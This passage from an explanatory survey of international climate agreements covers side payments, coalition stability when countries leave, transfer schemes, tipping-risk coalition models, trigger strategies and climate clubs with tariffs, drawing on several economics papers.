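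Country 2 now offers country 1 a payment of 1,600 a year, forever, for following the planner's rule. The payments are worth 32,000 today and the lost output comes to 31,900, so country 1 gains by signing. Country 2 also gains, because cooperation is worth about 76,900 to it before it pays anything. But after 12 years country 1's yearly cost passes 1,600 and keeps rising, so from then on country 1 does better by leaving.

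The plan meets the first condition when it is signed but fails the second condition 12 years later. Country 2 can fix this by paying slightly more than ½τ² each year, so that the payment rises with the cost.

### What the others do when one leaves

The next example has ten identical countries, and each unit of emissions does every country harm t, counting all later years. A country acting alone sets a tax of t, and the planner sets a tax of 10t. As before, a tax of τ cuts a country's emissions by τ units and costs it ½τ². The table shows what a country gains from one year's cuts, compared with no policy, in units of t².

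| | Gain |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 9.5 |
| All ten countries cooperate | 50 |
| One country leaves and nine go on: the leaver | 81.5 |
| One country leaves and nine go on: each of the nine | 41.5 |

If the agreement collapses whenever a country leaves, the leaver's gain falls from 50 to 9.5, so no country leaves. If the other nine continue without it, the leaver's gain rises to 81.5. Transfers cannot remove this incentive to leave, because giving all ten countries 81.5 would take 815 in total, and full cooperation produces only 500.

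Under the second assumption, no coalition of more than three countries is stable in this example, however many countries there are. In a coalition of three, each member would set a tax of 3t. World emissions would then fall by 16t, compared with 10t without an agreement and 100t under the planner.

Results like this go back to the early 1990s. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, recount that agreements in the first models of voluntary participation typically had only two or three members. Later work with quadratic benefits and costs put the maximum at four. Another branch of the literature finds that all countries can cooperate. Grabisch and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models assume happens when a country leaves. The pessimistic models assume that the remaining members stay together,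 while the optimistic ones assume that a single departure destroys the coalition.

### Transfers over the whole path

*Win as a Team or Fail as Individuals* (Hillebrand, 2025) works out which payments would leave every region better off than without cooperation. Its model has ten regions that trade capital and fossil fuels freely. In the 2020s, the cooperative carbon tax is 117 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide in every region. Acting alone, the United States would charge 18 dollars, China 17, and Australia and New Zealand less than one. The low-income countries, where warming does the most damage relative to output, would charge 26.

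In the cooperative case, the regions pool their carbon tax revenue and each receives a fixed share of it. Free trade in capital also means that each region consumes a constant share of world consumption. Suppose that cooperation is worth as much to the world as a permanent rise in consumption of g. A region that would consume a share μ without cooperation is then better off with any share above

μ / (1 + g).

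If g is 5%, for example, a region with 20% of world consumption gains as long as its share stays above about 19%. Its earnings from capital, fuel and production pay for part of that consumption, and its share of the pooled revenue has to cover the rest. The regions' minimum revenue shares add up to less than one, so there are always many acceptable schemes, and the regions can bargain over the remaining revenue.

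The scheme requires an institution that collects and divides carbon tax revenue indefinitely. The regions also have to agree on how much damage each would suffer and how rich each would be without the treaty. Above all, they have to commit to staying in it. Hillebrand compares lifetime welfare from the first period onward, and the timing of payments makes no difference in his model because regions can borrow and lend freely. A region that received its money early could still leave, like country 1 above.

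A more serious objection is that his transfers protect a region against the collapse of all cooperation, but the other regions may keep cooperating when it leaves. In his simulations, if the United States stays out and the others cooperate, they charge 99 dollars and it charges 18. World emissions over the decade are then 35.6 billion tons of carbon, against 26.6 billion under full cooperation and 74.7 billion without any. Staying out could therefore be attractive, because the United States would benefit from about four fifths of the cut achieved under full cooperation without making its own contribution.

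Hillebrand replies that the same method gives transfers that improve on any given set of coalitions, including one in which a single large region stays out. That would satisfy one region that might leave, but the ten-country example shows that satisfying all such regions at once may be impossible. He leaves the formation and stability of coalitions to later research.

His noncooperative benchmark is open-loop, meaning each region takes the others' future emissions as given. He proves that no region wants to change its plan later if everyone has followed the equilibrium so far. This is weak time consistency, and he acknowledges that a Markov perfect equilibrium would be a stronger result.

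### Transfers period by period

An older transfer scheme addresses the second condition directly. In *Transfers to sustain dynamic core-theoretic cooperation in international stock pollutant control* (Germain, Toint and colleagues, 2003), countries renegotiate in every period after observing the stock of pollution, and the noncooperative benchmark is a feedback equilibrium.

The calculation of payments between countries starts with the final period. It compares each country's costs with and without cooperation and sets payments that make every country better off cooperating. One period earlier, the countries know that they will cooperate in the last one, so a country that refuses to cooperate now expects one period in which everyone acts alone, followed by a return to cooperation. New payments make cooperation better than this fallback for every country, and the calculation then moves back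 another period.

In each period, country i receives

its own extra abatement cost − mᵢ × (all countries' extra abatement costs).

The extra cost is how much more a country spends on emission cuts under cooperation than it would in the fallback. The weight mᵢ is the country's share of the harm that one more unit of pollution would do to all countries from then on. Money therefore flows from countries with much to lose from pollution to countries that make expensive cuts. If damage is linear, or if abatement costs meet a technical condition, no group of countries can do better by making its own agreement.

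Germain and colleagues applied the scheme to a climate model with three regions and ten-year periods. The table shows the results for the first decade, in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | Gain from cooperating without transfers | Transfer received | Gain with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialized countries | 41.6 | −10.3 | 31.3 |
| China | −12.8 | 17.3 | 4.5 |
| Rest of the world | 51.7 | −6.9 | 44.7 |

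Without payments, China loses from cooperation because it must prevent 30% of its emissions at the optimum, compared with 14% in the industrialized countries. It would lose in every later decade too, so it needs a new payment each decade. The payment falls to 9.6 billion dollars by the first decade of the 22nd century. The rest of the world pays until about 2060 and then receives small amounts.

Germain and colleagues also calculated the transfers needed under a single negotiation at the start, using an open-loop benchmark. China would receive 240 billion dollars, compared with a total of 222 billion under repeated negotiation. The rest of the world would receive 44 billion instead of paying 20 billion. Countries emit more in a feedback equilibrium, which raises the transfers needed to persuade them to cooperate, but a country that expects cooperation to resume soon needs less because it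 is already closer to the optimum.

Regions have to commit for only one period at a time, although a decade is longer than most governments last. They also need to know one another's abatement costs and damages, and a country that exaggerated its costs would receive more money. The objection about leaving still applies, because the scheme assumes that if one country refuses, all countries act alone for the rest of the period. Germain and colleagues concede that they treat cooperation as secured once everyone benefits from it. They suggest that later work should derive cooperation as a noncooperative equilibrium and study what happens after a breach. They say they aim to find payments that make agreements less likely to break, and they don't claim to describe real negotiations.

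### A coalition that shrinks as the world warms

*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies which regions stay out of an agreement and whether membership lasts. Yongyang Cai also helped build DIRESCU, but with a different team. The model has twelve regions based on RICE and includes a possible tipping event. Emissions follow feedback rules, both under any given coalition and in the benchmark without one.

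The only continuous state variable is the global temperature, T, which rises by λ = 0.0021°C for every billion tons of carbon emitted. Write πᵢ for the benefit that region i gets from its emissions qᵢ, Dᵢ for its yearly damage and Q for world emissions. After the tipping event, damage is higher by a factor of 1 + ℓ. The value function of a coalition S then satisfies

rV(T) = max over members' emissions of { Σ [(1 + c)πᵢ(qᵢ) − (1 + ℓ)Dᵢ(T)] + V′(T)λQ },

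where the sum runs over the members. The value function of an outsider j satisfies

rWⱼ(T) = max over qⱼ of { πⱼ(qⱼ) − (1 + ℓ)Dⱼ(T) + Wⱼ′(T)λQ }.

The coalition counts the harm to all its members, while the outsider counts only the harm to itself. Members also receive a small bonus, c, which stands for shared technology, investment and lower tariffs. The bonus is 0.6% of their benefit from emissions if every region joins, and less in a smaller coalition.

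Before tipping, the equations don't include the factor 1 + ℓ, but each has an extra term for the risk of tipping. For the coalition, this term is H(T) × (value after tipping − value now), where H is the yearly probability of tipping. H is zero up to 2°C and then rises by 0.7 percentage points per degree, so it is 0.35% at 2.5°C. In the main case ℓ is 1, so tipping doubles the damage.

A coalition is stable if no region would do better by joining or leaving it. Members share the coalition's payoff according to the Shapley value, which gives each region the average amount it adds to the total over every order in which the members could have joined.

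All twelve regions cooperate at first, but the coalition shrinks as the temperature rises. India leaves around 2046, when warming reaches 2°C and tipping becomes possible. A group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event, which occurs in 2060 in the simulation. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the other high-income regions stay throughout.

A coalition responds to warming more strongly than an outsider because each further degree harms all its members. For identical regions without the membership bonus, Cai, Cui and colleagues prove that the gap between an outsider's emissions and a member's widens as the world warms. A country that leaves therefore avoids a larger cut when the world is hotter. This does not prove that a country gains by leaving, and the finding that the coalition shrinks is numerical.

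Tipping risk leads a coalition with fixed membership to cut its emissions, since it has more to lose. But it also makes leaving the coalition more attractive, and regions that leave emit more. In the main case the second effect is larger, so tipping risk raises world emissions.

The regions that leave also matter most for the climate. Emissions are almost the same with a coalition of only high-income regions as with no coalition, while a coalition of only emerging and developing regions brings them close to their level under full cooperation.

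Transfers help hold the coalition together. Without them, it remains reasonably stable at low temperatures, but Shapley payments keep it larger as the tipping threshold approaches. Calculating these payments requires an accurate estimate of what every possible coalition could achieve, and twelve regions can form 4,083 coalitions.

The model's main weakness is that a region deciding whether to join values each coalition as if membership would never change, even though membership does change later in the simulation. A region that foresaw India's departure in 2046 might act differently in 2040. Cai, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they compare stable coalitions at different temperatures and do not derive a path of joining and leaving. They also pick the coalition with the highest total payoff when several are stable, so their results lean toward the best case.

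If the loss from tipping is larger, some regions leave the agreement earlier. If damage rises with the fourth power of temperature, the European Union and the other high-income regions leave for a time and later return. The analysis assumes smooth value functions, which excludes rules that jump at certain temperatures.

### Joining and leaving one country at a time

Even if a large coalition would be stable, countries might never reach it. Grabisch and colleagues model how coalitions form as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current coalition. At each step, one country that would gain by joining or leaving does so. The more a country would gain, the more likely it is to be the one that moves. The process ends when no country would gain by moving.

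The emissions game is static, so pollution does not build up and the benchmark is a one-shot Nash equilibrium. In the main example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. World emissions are 15.7 without an agreement and 11.3 if all four countries cooperate.

If leaving is free, the process always ends with two of the three vulnerable countries in a coalition. World emissions are then 14.4, which achieves about 28% of the reduction that full cooperation would bring. Country 4 never wants to join an existing coalition. Its payoff would be 3.1 in the full coalition, compared with 4.5 outside it.

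Grabisch and colleagues then add a cost of leaving, which could be a payment or damage to a country's reputation. The coalition of all four countries is stable if this cost is at least 1.424, but the process reaches that coalition in only 19% of cases and otherwise still stops at two members. The cost keeps members from leaving but gives outsiders no reason to join. All four join only if country 4 happens to move first, after which each vulnerable country gains by joining.

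The 19% comes from the convention that a country's chance of moving first is proportional to what it earns on its own, so it is not a forecast. More generally, the order in which countries join can decide the outcome, so bringing in reluctant countries early may help. Once all four have joined, a division based on what each added as the group grew gives country 4 its 4.5 and leaves the others better off than they would be alone.

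The model assumes a penalty for leaving but does not specify its source. Grabisch and colleagues suggest that a departure harms the remaining signatories, who have to run the agreement with fewer members. They also note that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. Those departures suggest that the penalty for leaving a real climate treaty has sometimes been too small to keep members in.

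### Trigger strategies

A trigger strategy can deter countries that would otherwise gain by cheating. If one country breaches the agreement, all of them return to their noncooperative policies. The example with ten identical countries shows when this threat is enough to prevent cheating.

A country that cheats while the other nine still charge the full cooperative tax of 10t has a yearly gain of 90.5 instead of 50, an increase of 40.5. Once the others respond, its gain drops to 9.5, which is 40.5 less than under cooperation. Cheating therefore pays only if the others take so long to respond that discounting has more than halved the weight of the punishment. With a discount rate of r, this takes

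ln 2 / r

years, or about 14 years at a rate of 5% and 69 years at 1%. The answer depends neither on the number of countries nor on the amount of pollution already in the air, so an agreement that holds at the start will also hold later.

The limit is similar in the original two-country game, where each unit of pollution does more harm than the last. At the planner's steady state and a discount rate of 5%, a country gains from cheating only if the other country keeps following the planner's rule for about 15 years before it notices.

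*A Strategic Analysis of Global Warming* (Dutta and Radner, 2009) uses a dynamic game in which damage is likewise proportional to the stock of greenhouse gases. Its noncooperative benchmark, called business as usual, is a feedback equilibrium in which a country's emissions do not depend on that stock. The threat of returning to business as usual can support lower emissions. This threat is credible in one sense, because business as usual is an equilibrium from any state, so no country acts against its own interest by punishing when the others do too.

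A trigger strategy needs no court or world government, but countries must be able to observe one another's emissions and care enough about the future. They must also be willing to let cooperation end if a country cheats, which is the most doubtful requirement. At the planner's steady state in the two-country game, each country's welfare is about −1,800 if the punishment is carried out and 11,100 if they forgive the cheater and start again. A government that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear the punishment.

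A treaty can reduce this problem by setting strict conditions for readmission. The cheater might have to cut its emissions by more than its share for several years, which would leave the others better off during the punishment than if they had forgiven it. But the cheater has to accept these terms. Grabisch and colleagues consider trigger strategies well established in theory but possibly hard to apply between governments.

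Trigger strategies also work only on countries that lose when cooperation ends. A country that suffers no harm from warming loses nothing from a return to business as usual, so the others have to pay it to join or threaten to withhold something it values, such as access to their markets.

### Tariffs on countries that stay out

Nordhaus (2015) proposed a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example 25 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a tariff on imports from countries that stay out. He called the club an idealized solution that "will never exist in its pure form". In his simulations, all 15 regions joined when the carbon price was up to 25 dollars and the tariff was above 10%.

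In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) asks which carbon tax, tariff and membership would be best for the world when countries are free to leave. The model is static, so the climate does not change while countries decide. The benchmark is a Nash equilibrium in which each country picks its own carbon tax and tariffs. Some countries might even subsidize fossil fuels in that equilibrium if doing so improved the prices at which they trade.

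A country weighs the cost of the club's carbon tax against the cost of facing the club's tariffs. Even a prohibitive tariff can take away only what the country gains from trade, so above some carbon tax, no tariff is high enough to keep the country in. The club's designer therefore has to choose between a small club with a high tax and a large one with a lower tax.

Europe, China and Southeast Asia trade heavily, so they would join even with a fairly high carbon tax. Some countries in South Asia, Africa and the Middle East would join only if the tax were lower. Russia and several other oil and gas producers would lose so much from a carbon tax, and so little from tariffs, that leaving them out is better than lowering the tax enough to attract them.

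The best club has changed between versions of the model. The table compares Bourany's 2024 draft, the March 2025 version, and the abstract of a December 2025 talk from Columbia University's *Sustainable Development Seminar* (2025). Taxes are in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

| | Club's tax | Tariff | Best tax without free-riding | Outside the club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 100 | 50% | 150 | Russia and former Soviet countries |
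| March 2025 | 110 | 50% | 130 | Russia, former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Iran |
| December 2025 | 120 | 90% | 200 | Russia, Gulf countries, Nigeria |

The club's tax is 60% to 85% of the tax that would be best without free-riding. Between the last two versions, the club's tax rose by only 10 dollars, while the best tax without free-riding rose by 70. This fits the argument that gains from trade limit the tax a club can charge, however much harm carbon does.

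Bourany also tried other instruments in the March 2025 version. A tariff based on the carbon content of imports would have to use a price of 1,250 dollars per ton to replace the 50% tariff. Production typically emits only about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar of output, so a price of 100 dollars would add just 3 cents to a dollar's worth of goods. Tariffs on oil and gas work much better because they hit the main producers directly, and with them the club can include every country. Payments to poorer members help too, but the most the club could raise is about 350 billion dollars. (The draft prints "millions", but compares the sum with the 300 billion a year agreed at the 2024 climate summit.)

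The club needs no world government, but a hypothetical planner still sets its tax and tariff for the good of the world. Bourany interprets the planner's choice as the result of bargaining between members, who would find it easier to agree on one tax and one tariff than on many separate targets. Members must also be willing to impose tariffs that hurt their own consumers. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* contrasts such clubs with border taxes that a government can impose by itself, an approach that assumes worldwide cooperation is unlikely.

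Retaliation is probably the strongest objection, since countries outside the club could impose tariffs of their own. Bourany finds that retaliation gives members more reason to leave when the carbon tax is high and tariffs are moderate. But in the model, a club that is already large can threaten a trade war that outsiders would lose, and this threat can bring in every country at a very high carbon tax. The threat works only if governments believe that members would fight a trade war that also hurts them.

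Bourany's model cannot show whether a club would last as the world warms. Cai, Cui and colleagues studied penalties in their dynamic model, where the penalty is a percentage of an outsider's benefit from emissions. The rate needed to keep all twelve regions together rises with the temperature. It jumps when tipping becomes possible and again when tipping happens. At every temperature, the penalty rate is higher than the membership bonus that would have the same effect.

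When both are set at 0.6%, penalties and bonuses support coalitions of similar size. Penalties lead to lower emissions, especially after tipping, while bonuses lead to higher total payoffs. If members bear half the cost of the penalties they impose, penalties enlarge the coalition less and emissions are higher. A tariff that a club fixed in the 2020s could therefore be too low by the 2040s, when raising it would also cost the club's own members more.
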